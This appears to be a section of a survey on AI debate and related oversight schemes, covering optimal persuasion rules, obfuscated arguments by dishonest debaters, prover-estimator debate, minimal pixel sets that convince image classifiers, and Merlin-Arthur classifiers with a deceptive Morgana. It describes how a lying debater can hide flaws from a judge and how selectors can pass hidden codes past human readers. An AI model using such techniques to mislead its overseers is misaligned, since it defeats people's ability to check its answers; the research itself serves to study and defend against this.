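
### The best rule for a judge who can check only one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, calculate how much a judge should allow for selective evidence in a simple case with one speaker. A request has two aspects, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and it deserves approval if the values add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both values and always wants approval, but the judge can check only one value.

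A listener who ignores the speaker and checks the first aspect should approve if it is at least 1/2, and will be wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the speaker choose the aspect doesn't help if the listener keeps the same threshold. The speaker shows the higher value, so the listener approves every request with either aspect at least 1/2, and the error rate is still 1/4. Raising the threshold to 2/3 compensates for the speaker's choice and reduces the error rate to 1/6, which Glazer and Rubinstein prove is the lowest possible.

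Another example is equivalent to exclusive-or. A lawyer claims that two testimonies contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. If each testimony has two equally likely values, 0 and 1, seeing one value provides no information about whether they differ, so a judge who ignored how the testimony was chosen would be right half the time. But the judge could require the lawyer to show a testimony with the value 1. The lawyer can always do this if the testimonies differ and never if both are 0, so the judge is wrong only when both are 1. This raises the judge's accuracy to 75%, the best achievable, even though the same evidence would be worthless if picked at random.

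A speaker also chooses evidence differently when the judge allows for selection. With the naive judge, each side shows its strongest clues. *Selected Facts* examines a speaker who always wants a proposal accepted and a receiver who wants it accepted only if its average value is high enough. In the speaker's best equilibrium, the speaker does not always reveal the strongest fact in its favour, so the receiver has to consider that the speaker may be understating its case. The record of such an exchange might not contain the most informative facts.

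### Equal evidence with unequal force

Even the best possible judge may have to treat equally important evidence unequally. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a question with five independent aspects, each favouring one of two sides. The right answer is the side that most aspects favour, so all five count equally. The judge can hear only two arguments, and each debater can raise only aspects that favour their own side.

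Suppose a single speaker presents both arguments. If any two favourable aspects were enough to win, the listener would be wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both arguments to come from the same group. A speaker with a majority of favourable aspects can always find such a pair, while one with only two usually can't, so the listener is wrong in only 4 cases.

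Having two debaters speak in turn reduces the number to three. The table shows an optimal rule, under which the second debater wins only by giving one of the listed replies.

| First debater's argument | Winning replies |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspects 3 and 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspects 2 and 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspects 1 and 4 |

Aspect 2 defeats aspect 1, but aspect 3 does not, although aspects 2 and 3 are equally relevant to the answer. Aspect 1 doesn't defeat aspect 3 either, so the result between those two depends on which comes first. The rule works because it tests whether a debater has a particular reply available, which indicates how many aspects favour each side. A reader who took the record as an explanation could easily conclude, wrongly, that aspect 2 matters more than aspect 3. When the two debaters speak simultaneously, the best rule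 is wrong in the equivalent of five cases, so adding an opponent improves on a single speaker here only if the opponent can reply.

People may apply such rules without being told to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally favourable report on either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this may reflect the logic of good debate rules rather than a simple fallacy, but call for more experiments. The answers don't show that the students were following such a rule. They could equally have preferred the adjacent day out of conversational habit, which a debater could exploit.

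## One line of argument in place of all the reasons

A debate's record might be useful even though it leaves out most of the important evidence. Irving and colleagues accept that the reason for an answer is a whole tree of possible arguments, containing every point, reply and reply to a reply. No judge could read it all, but they argue that a single path through the tree, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the rest.

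### The holiday and the game of Go

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence isn't a good reason to stop, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport.

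The debaters don't list everything relevant, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, and they can't change their answers. If Alice responds to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to rebut her first answer. These rules keep the debate short. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough. Bob will name a better place if there is one, so Alice can win only by starting with the best.

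The speed of the passport service decides this debate. It matters to the answer because a trip to Bali would be impossible without it. But it would help with almost any foreign destination, so someone who read the record as an explanation would learn what makes the trip possible but very little about why to choose Bali.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai called the passport example unrealistic because Alice would know about the expedited service and wouldn't mention the passport. Wei Dai also said that if honesty is the best strategy, both debaters will probably give the same answer. Irving replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter once both have given the same true answer, though he agreed that nobody has a satisfying picture of near-optimal debates. The rest of the game does matter if the debate is meant to explain the answer, since debaters who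 agree may reveal nothing useful, as in the 2026 pixel games.

Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, and even a novice can count the final score. They note elsewhere that an amateur can easily tell who won a game but not which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Similarly, someone who reads a debate's record may see who won without being able to tell which arguments were mistaken.

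### A tree with four endings

An invented game shows what a single path leaves out. The first player, who wants a high score, chooses A or B. The second player, who wants a low score, then chooses between 5 and 7 after A, or between 9 and 1 after B. The second player would choose 5 after A and 1 after B, so the first player chooses A and the game is worth 5.

The record contains only A and 5, and omits the 1 that gives the first player a reason to avoid B. If the 1 had been an 8, the second player could do no better than 8 after B, so the first player would choose B and the game would be worth 8.

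| Ending | In the record? | Change that would alter the game's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 after A | Yes | Any change |
| 7 after A | No | Lowering it below 5 |
| 9 after B | No | None |
| 1 after B | No | Raising it above 5 |

Three of the four endings are causally important, but the record contains only one of them. To prove that the game is worth at least 5, the first player has to show both endings after A. To prove that it is worth at most 5, the second player has to show the endings worth 5 and 1. The ending in the record is the one that both proofs share. In a ten-move game with two options at each move, the two proofs together contain 63 of the 1,024 endings, and the record still contains only one.

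Someone who trusts the players can still infer from the record that B is probably worth no more than 5, because a strong first player would have chosen B if it were worth more. This inference depends on the players' skill. If the first player expects the second to blunder, it may choose B and end up with a 9, and someone reading the record would then infer the wrong value.

The inference also relies on the judge. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a single path may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. With strong debaters and a competent judge, the path is a good reason to believe the verdict, but it still doesn't list the components the answer depends on.

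### Checking one step out of a thousand

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that a judge can decide a yes-or-no computation with s simple steps by reading only about log₂ s + 3 bits, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,024 bits are 1. Debaters who could only reveal features failed on this exclusive-or question, but here they can also make claims about intermediate results. Alice, who argues for "even", combines the bits in pairs, then keeps combining the results until one bit is left, and writes down the result of all 1,023 steps. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads 13 bits, of which 10 identify the step Bob chose and 3 give its two inputs and its result.

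If the true answer is "odd", Alice must have falsified at least one step, and Bob can find it. The judge then reaches the right verdict after seeing at most two of the original bits, although changing any one of the 1,024 would change the answer. Alice determines which bits the judge sees by choosing where to put her false step. The same question could therefore produce about a thousand different records, all with the correct verdict.

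### The pixel that nobody reveals

In the cat-or-dog game, the debaters can also draw rectangles on a blank background to show the judge where things are. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice truthfully argues for a cat and says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the picture shows a dog in a field and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around it. They continue until they disagree about a pixel for which Bob has no plausible explanation, and Alice reveals that pixel.

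The revealed pixel is therefore the one that exposed Bob's lie, and a different lie could have led to a different pixel. If Bob had accepted that it was a green eye, the record would contain only Alice's description of the eye, which may be the best evidence in the picture.

Irving and colleagues played this game only informally, on a prototype website. They report that lying was extremely difficult as long as the debaters knew how to play, but they give no figures and leave formal experiments for later.

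Others who tried the game found single pixels less useful than they expected. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but one light pixel could equally be a whisker, a reflection or a patch of white fur. A liar can safely misdescribe the contrast between neighbouring pixels, because no single pixel disproves the claim. Small lies about shades are also hard to punish. If a liar calls a light grey pixel medium grey, revealing that pixel proves little to a judge who can't see its surroundings, and it uses up the only pixel the honest debater can reveal. In one game, a player revealed a dark grey pixel and said it was part of the pupil, and the opponent had to reveal the nearly black pixel beside it to show that the real pupil was elsewhere.

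One proposed remedy is to have the debaters state exact colour values, so that even a small misstatement is a provable lie. The honest debater could then list many values without revealing any pixels. But the judge would have to reconstruct part of the picture from numbers, and debate is supposed to save the judge's time. The debaters could also agree on every pixel and still disagree about what the pixels mean. One player argued for a cat by pointing out its tortoiseshell colouring, but a judge who didn't already know that dogs don't have this colouring couldn't have learned it from any pixel.

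### Answers that rest on many weak points

A single line of argument is enough only if a debater can win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's points. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule causes trouble when an answer rests on several weak pieces of evidence, each easy to criticise. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

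Wei Dai objected that an honest debater with limited time will inevitably overstate some points and understate others. The opponent can choose half of the points, spend twice as long on each and attack the most overstated one. If a debater makes ten points and is equally likely to overstate or understate each, the chance of overstating at least one is 99.9%. The errors may cancel out in the overall answer, but the opponent needs only one overstatement to attack. This disadvantage is separate from the shortage of turns that hurt the side with twenty weak clues in the feature debate.

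Christiano replied that he was fairly optimistic about finding a mechanism to prevent this. One option would be to train a model to predict how a debate about each point would end, so that the judge could take all the points into account.

Wei Dai also expected short debates to favour answers with short justifications. A debater defending a computer program might be unable to explain in a few sentences why its design is good, so it would have reason to write small, fast programs instead. Irving answered that this could equally be described as a preference for answers people can be confident in, and that it was too early to say which description was more accurate.

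### Flaws that neither debater can find

All of this assumes that a strong opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments with human debaters and judges that cast doubt on this. Dishonest debaters could often construct what the paper calls an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by examining small parts of it.

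One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes and extremely hard to factor. An honest debater can prove that it has smaller prime factors by using a test that doesn't find them. The liar says it has none, picks a number X, and claims that no factors lie below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't reliably tell which, because anyone who could would be able to factor the number. The liar can keep dividing the ranges, and whichever range the opponent challenges will almost certainly contain no factor. The debate then ends on a true statement that appears to support a false answer.

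Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they found no way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one debater says there is probably an error somewhere, the other says there probably isn't, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted only if checking parts at random would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

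*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* traces the difficulty to a difference in length. An AI system may reach an answer through a short computation, while the version a person could judge is too long for the system to write out. Barnes and Christiano similarly note that an honest debater may have relied on intuitions or shortcuts that it has to replace with a longer argument for the judge. The record then wouldn't even explain why the debater believed its answer.

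### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the same way. This repeats until the last subclaim, which a human judges. Alice scores more the further Bob's estimates are from the results of these checks, but only if she was right about whether they were too high or too low.

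Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice gains very little from the obfuscation, even though Bob never finds the false subclaim.

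Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by lowering many probabilities slightly, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Without stability, the protocol may reject a correct argument, but Bob can still beat a dishonest prover on average. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

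*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees that hold for each question rather than on average. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors or draw one of her subclaims at random for further debate. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do so, but most do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has about a one in four chance of drawing one of those 17, and he can repeat the debate to improve his odds. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her majority, so Bob objects and she loses.

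Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks humans for verdicts. The number of debates needed still grows quickly with the number of levels. With the same one in four chance at each of three levels, Bob would catch a false answer in at least one in 64 debates.

If 66 papers really support the claim, none of them is causally important on its own, because 17 would have to fail before the majority changed. Yet the debate may examine only one of them, and Alice would lose if she had misreported it. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, every one of them is causally important, and the protocol rejects the argument. Under Li and colleagues' definition of sensitivity, if Bob objects to any sensitivity above 4, each step of an argument he accepts can contain at most four subclaims that would individually change the conclusion, however many subclaims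 the step has.

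## Small pixel sets that convince image classifiers

In the pixel debates, the judge was an image classifier and the players searched for pixels that would raise its score for a class. Researchers also run this kind of search without debaters to find out how little of an image a classifier needs to give its usual answer. Their results suggest which pixels could win a debate judged by that classifier.

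### How backward selection finds a sufficient set

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of input components on which a model still reaches its decision when all the others are masked. They mask a pixel by replacing its value with its average over the data set. Let f(S) be the classifier's confidence in a class when only the pixels in S are unmasked, and let τ be a chosen threshold. S is a sufficient input subset if f(S) ≥ τ and no smaller subset of S reaches the threshold.

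An image has far too many possible sets to check them all, so Carter and colleagues use a procedure called backward selection:

1. Start with the whole image. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and note the classifier's confidence.
2. Remove the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and put it on top of a pile.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left. The pixels removed last are now at the top of the pile.
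4. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels from the top of the pile until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the sufficient set.
5. Mask that set and run the search again on the rest of the image, stopping when the remaining pixels no longer reach τ.

With the judge in the three-feature debate, this search can miss the only feature that determines the true answer. Suppose x1 and x2 agree and the threshold is 85%. The search removes x3 first because that doesn't lower the judge's confidence, then x1, which leaves the confidence at 90%, and finally x2. Restoring x2 alone brings the confidence back to 90%, so x2 is a sufficient set. The other two features together give only 73%, so the search stops with x2 as its only set.

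Working backwards helps when pixels matter only in combination. If two pixels raise the confidence only when both are visible, a search that adds one pixel at a time finds no gain from adding either. The backward search continues after the confidence first falls below τ, because the confidence may recover later. The resulting set is minimal in that no single pixel can be dropped, but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image.

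A 32 by 32 pixel image requires 524,800 runs of the classifier, and a 299 by 299 image requires about 4 billion. For large images, a later version of the method removes 100 pixels at a time, using the gradient to estimate how masking each pixel would affect the confidence. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

### Confident answers from 5% of an image

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The pixel sets sufficient for 99% confidence averaged only 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 of 1,024 pixels, and looked like scattered dots. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

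They then kept 5% of every image, choosing the pixels that backward selection removed last, and set the rest to zero. On average, the networks were 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on these fragments than on whole images. The search tries half a million masked versions of each image, so this confidence could be a quirk, like the rare masks that exploited the frozen judge in the 2026 debates. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the fragments alone. The table shows percent accuracy on test images.

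| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Whole images | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Whole images | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The new networks lost almost no accuracy, although 95% of every image was missing. Four volunteers did much worse on fragments of 100 images that the original networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half, compared with about 94% for whole images and 10% for guessing.

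The volunteers saw no training images, while the new networks learned from tens of thousands of labelled fragments. The comparison therefore shows that people don't recognise the object in these pixels, but leaves open whether they could learn the patterns with practice.

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to be 90% confident. It classified 77.2% of whole images correctly, and 73.9% of images reduced to a selected 10% of their pixels. New networks trained on the selected 10% reached 71.4% accuracy, while those trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%, so a random 10% was enough for most of the accuracy.

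### What the selection gives away

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the data. That may be only partly true, because a network with access to the whole image selected the pixels to support its own answer. The selection itself can reveal the answer, as in the example of the boats and islands.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on masks that showed which pixels an explanation method had picked, without the pixels' colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole images. They did not test backward selection, so applying their result to the overinterpretation study is an inference.

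Some of Carter and colleagues' results support that inference. A new network's accuracy depended mainly on which network had selected the pixels. ResNet20 scored 94.9% on pixels selected by ResNet18, although it scores only 92.5% on whole images. ResNet18 scored 92.5% on pixels selected by ResNet20, well below its 95.2% on whole images. These scores would be expected if the new networks had learned to recover the selecting network's answer, including its mistakes. Carter and colleagues instead interpret the results as evidence that the pixels contain signals that any network can use.

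On ImageNet, Inception v3 networks trained on selected pixels were about 7 points more accurate than those trained on random pixels. But they were nearly 2 points less accurate (83.7% against 85.4%) when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. This pattern would appear if the selected pixels mostly conveyed one network's top guess, since they would then help little whenever that guess was wrong.

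A cleaner test would be to train a network on random fragments and then evaluate it on the selected ones. That network could use the pixels' colours and positions but could not have learned how the selector chooses them. Carter and colleagues report no such test.

### Valid evidence that has nothing to do with the object

Pixels can still be evidence about a label without showing any of the object. In a photograph of a giant panda, the sufficient set included bamboo. In one of a pizza, the set included pixels along the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues also describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers that were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer.

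In those photographs, a ruler predicts cancer well, so it has high precision and carries information about the diagnosis. But erasing the ruler wouldn't change whether the patient has cancer, and a ruler would predict nothing at a clinic that photographs every mole beside one. Measuring test accuracy can't reveal this problem if the test photographs come from the same clinics as the training photographs.

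Neither property determines whether the ruler would be decisive for a particular network, because one network might rely on the ruler and another on the mole's outline. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network classified its own 5% fragments with 94.8% accuracy. On those fragments, a second ResNet18 trained separately on the same data scored only 25.8%, ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and VGG16 scored 27.5%. Yet new networks could learn to classify the fragments almost perfectly, so fragments can have predictive value even if a particular network misclassifies them.

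A sufficient set may not be necessary even for the network it convinces, because the rest of the image may contain another sufficient set. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reserves the term "complete explanation" for a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. A debate judge that saw the whole image would not need a set that is sufficient but unnecessary, but that set can be decisive when it is the only evidence the judge sees.

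The location of the pixels also depends partly on the search method. One network's CIFAR-10 fragments clustered along the bottom edge, mostly because of how the procedure broke ties, and random tie-breaking moved them towards the centre. On ImageNet, the sufficient sets clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues attribute to reliance on backgrounds. But they found those sets with the gradient method, which also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. They reply that every set passed a check on the network itself. This shows that border pixels can be enough, but not that the network depends on them when given the whole photograph.

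### Results on newer classifiers

The overinterpretation study used mostly older networks and gave only a few examples from one vision transformer, a newer design. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers, including transformers with up to about a billion parameters. It counted a set of pixels as sufficient if the set reproduced the classifier's top answer, whatever the classifier's confidence.

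The sets averaged between 5% and 25% of the image, and the largest transformer needed 5.4%. Sets from the best classifiers of five designs overlapped little, scoring between 0.14 and 0.30 against one another on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). All of these classifiers mistook one grey fox for a hyena, and none of their sets included the fox's black-striped tail, which a person would use to identify it.

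But these sets were more closely tied to the object than the CIFAR-10 dots were. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which sets found by their method almost always overlapped the area people had outlined as the object. Their sets for Inception v3 were much larger, at 24% of the image compared with 9% in the 2020 study, even though sets in the 2020 study had to produce 90% confidence. The two studies used different images, but the gap suggests that backward selection is better at finding tiny sets that happen to be enough for a network's classification.

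The studies also disagree about whether misclassified images have smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues found that they do on CIFAR-10, and took this as a sign that overinterpretation harms accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the sets for misclassified images were larger by an average of 2.6% of the image. A small set therefore does not reliably indicate that an answer is wrong.

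Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searched for pixels that still produced the original class when the rest of the image was filled with blurred and distorted copies of the same picture, rather than blanked out. The pixels also had to do this after random crops, rotations and colour changes. In their examples, the resulting masks mostly followed the object. With only the top 10% of pixels kept and the rest filled in from their neighbours, two transformers gave the original class average probabilities of 74% and 76%, compared with 56% and 59% for the best competing method.

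Different networks still relied on different regions. Masks for a transformer and a convolutional network shared only 13% of their combined area, while masks from repeated searches on the same network shared about 60%. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that what counts as sufficient evidence depends on the architecture. Their results also suggest that a search finds more meaningful pixels when the evidence has to survive small changes to the image.

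### What a judge with these habits would reward

None of these studies had debaters, so any conclusions about debate are inferences. Suppose the judge becomes 99% confident in "panda" when shown a patch of bamboo. As with the quirks of the 2018 judge, an honest debater then has the same incentive as a liar to show whichever pixels score highest, even if they aren't part of the animal.

Bamboo predicts pandas in that collection, so if an opponent could speak and objected that bamboo isn't part of a panda, a judge interested only in the right label would have good reason to ignore the objection.

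Training the judge on debates with known answers should remove habits that cause mistakes. But relying on bamboo usually leads to the right label, so the training would not remove that habit and might even strengthen it. A replacement judge that learned from the same photographs could share the habit.

Carter and colleagues tried two partial remedies on classifiers. Averaging the answers of several networks increased both accuracy and the size of the sufficient sets. Hiding a random 20% of pixels during training and testing also produced larger sets. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1 to 3 points but raised it by 5 to 6 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. If the same held in debate, debaters facing a panel of judges would have to find evidence that persuaded several networks at once.

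The inference is weakest for the lying debater. Carter and colleagues searched only for pixels that supported the class a network already preferred, so they didn't measure how few pixels would support a false one. They also let one search choose every visible pixel, but in a debate the opponent would choose some of them and could spoil the set, as in the 2026 games. Their original networks had learned from whole images, whereas the judges in pixel debates learn from small fragments and may not have the same quirks.

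A set of 51 scattered pixels probably wouldn't convince a human judge, given how badly the volunteers did with them. The debater would have to show a person something recognisable, but that could still be part of the background, such as a patch of bamboo.

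## Classifiers that must resist a deceptive evidence selector

Some classifiers, like the text models described earlier, have a selector that picks out part of the input and a predictor that sees only that part. The selector is like an honest debater and the predictor is like a judge, but there is no opponent. Adding a deceptive opponent can expose a weakness in this setup.

### How a selector and a classifier agree on a code

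In the earlier example of boats and islands, the selector shows the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Turan calculates in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* that the sea provides one full bit of information about the class in the cropped images but none in the originals. Because the predictor learns only from the cropped images, it learns the code instead of what a boat looks like.

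Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training rewards both networks for right answers and a code is one way to get them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that it can even be the best way. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises the selector for each feature it shows, then the best selector shows at most one feature per input. With handwritten digits, it could show the first pixel for every 0, the second for every 1, and so on. The predictor would name every digit correctly from the position of that pixel, which would be in the top row and nearly always black.

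Wäldchen and colleagues credit Yu and colleagues with pointing out the problem in 2019. Jacovi and Goldberg later looked for traces of codes in three systems that select words from a text. Besides running the news-article test described earlier, they tried to predict each system's verdict on film reviews from the positions of the selected words. They were right 69% of the time for the oldest system, compared with 50% by chance. They also counted commas, dashes, capital letters and similar marks in the text selected from news articles. Using these counts, they could predict the systems' answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 41% using counts from the full text. A person reading the selected words would be unlikely to notice either signal.

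Designers can ban particular codes that an explainer might use to signal the answer. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer to pick words from which a simple "layperson" model could guess a classifier's answer. To prevent what they call a trivial protocol, they barred the explainer from using very common words such as "the". They also hid the classifier's answer from it more and more often during training, until it saw the answer only 20% of the time. But an explainer can often work out the likely answer from the text, and any pair of ordinary words could still signal it.

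### Deciding before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, predict-select-verify, which also removes codes. The predictor first answers from the full text, the selector then picks out words, and a final run checks that those words lead the predictor to the same answer. The selector can't influence the answer because the predictor has already given it. The method also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas on film reviews the three select-first systems made between 13% and 22% more errors than similar models that read the whole text.

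Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the order of selection and prediction also determines what a reader may conclude. People can take highlighted words as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence found afterwards to support it. Select-first systems appear to provide a summary but guarantee neither a summary nor evidence, while predict-first systems guarantee only evidence.

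Such evidence may still be meaningless to a person. Carter and colleagues' backward selection follows the same order, and on photographs it produced scattered dots. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections would pass the final check, so they also want the selected words to show why the predictor preferred its answer to a particular alternative.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues keep the select-first order and add a second selector that tries to deceive the classifier. They name the players after the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory, in which a powerful prover sends a proof to a limited verifier. Arthur, the classifier, receives a feature, which can be a whole set of pixels, and either names a class or answers "don't know". Merlin picks features to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks features to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur judges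 each feature by itself, without knowing who sent it.

Two rates describe how well Arthur does:

completeness = probability that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's feature

soundness = probability that Arthur does not name a wrong class from Morgana's feature

An answer of "don't know" therefore lowers completeness but not soundness. Anyone with labelled test data can measure both rates. Precision is much harder to measure directly, because a feature large enough to identify a class seldom appears in more than one image.

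Morgana breaks the code for boats and islands in four steps:

1. Arthur has learned to answer "boat" to the sea and "island" to the sky. Morgana shows him the sky from a picture of a boat, and he answers "island".
2. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur starts answering "don't know" to both.
3. Merlin can no longer get a right answer by showing the sea or the sky.
4. Merlin shows the boat or the island itself. Morgana can't copy this because a picture of an island contains no boat.

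The same pressure applies in the three-feature example, where x1 determines the answer and x2 matches x1 90% of the time. Suppose Arthur sees one feature at a time and trusts only x2. Merlin then gets the right answer in 90% of cases, and Morgana fools Arthur in the other 10%. If Arthur trusts only x1, completeness and soundness are both 100%. Training for both completeness and soundness therefore favours x1, but only because x2 is sometimes wrong. If x2 always matched x1, Morgana could never use it to deceive Arthur, and he would have no reason to prefer x1.

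### What a perfect Morgana guarantees

Wäldchen and colleagues first assume that Morgana finds a deceptive feature whenever one exists. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's feature doesn't lead him to the right class, or if Morgana's leads him to the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let ε be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails:

ε = min over Arthur, max over Morgana of P(Arthur fails)

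The min-max theorem for two classes states that once a share ε of the inputs is removed, every feature Merlin shows has a precision of 1 among the remaining inputs, so each feature fully determines the class.

The proof starts by removing every input on which Arthur fails. A feature that Merlin shows from a remaining boat picture then can't appear in any remaining island picture. If it did, Morgana could show Arthur that feature from the island picture and he would answer "boat", so the island picture would already have been removed.

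A data set of fish and fruit shows why the theorem has to remove inputs. It has two classes of seven images each:

| Class | Six images with | One image with |
|---|---|---|
| A | one fish each, all different | all six fruits |
| B | one fruit each, all different | all six fish |

Each fish appears once in class A and once in class B, so its precision is 0.5 and it provides no information about the class. The same is true of each fruit. Yet if Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly, Arthur is right about six images in seven. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool him, so ε is 2/14, or 1/7. Without those two images, any fish would prove class A.

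Wäldchen and colleagues call this quirk asymmetric feature correlation. The six fish are spread over six images in one class and packed into a single image in the other. For a feature z from a set F that Merlin uses for one class, they compare two probabilities, counting only images that contain something from F:

κ(z, F) = P(z appears | other class) / P(z appears | own class)

For each fish, this is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. The correlation of the whole data set, κ, is the highest average value that any set of features produces. κ can't exceed the number of features in one input, but that number is extremely large if any group of pixels counts as a feature.

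### When the selectors search imperfectly

A real Morgana will miss some deceptive features. A second theorem allows for this with a relative success rate, α. It considers inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for some class, and compares how often Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is wrong with how often Merlin does when it is right. Let εc be the shortfall in completeness and εs the shortfall in soundness, each for the class with the worse result, and let B be the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. Then

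precision ≥ 1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB))

Suppose completeness is 95%, soundness is 98% and the classes are equally common. The guarantee then depends on κ and α:

| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.27 | none |

The same two test scores can thus guarantee a great deal or nothing, depending on κ and α, which can't be calculated from the scores. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm that a data set has a low κ. They expect a high κ to do little harm in practice, because Merlin would have to learn a strategy that also works on new images, and because finding the right set of features may take too much computation. They cite *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) for the second reason.

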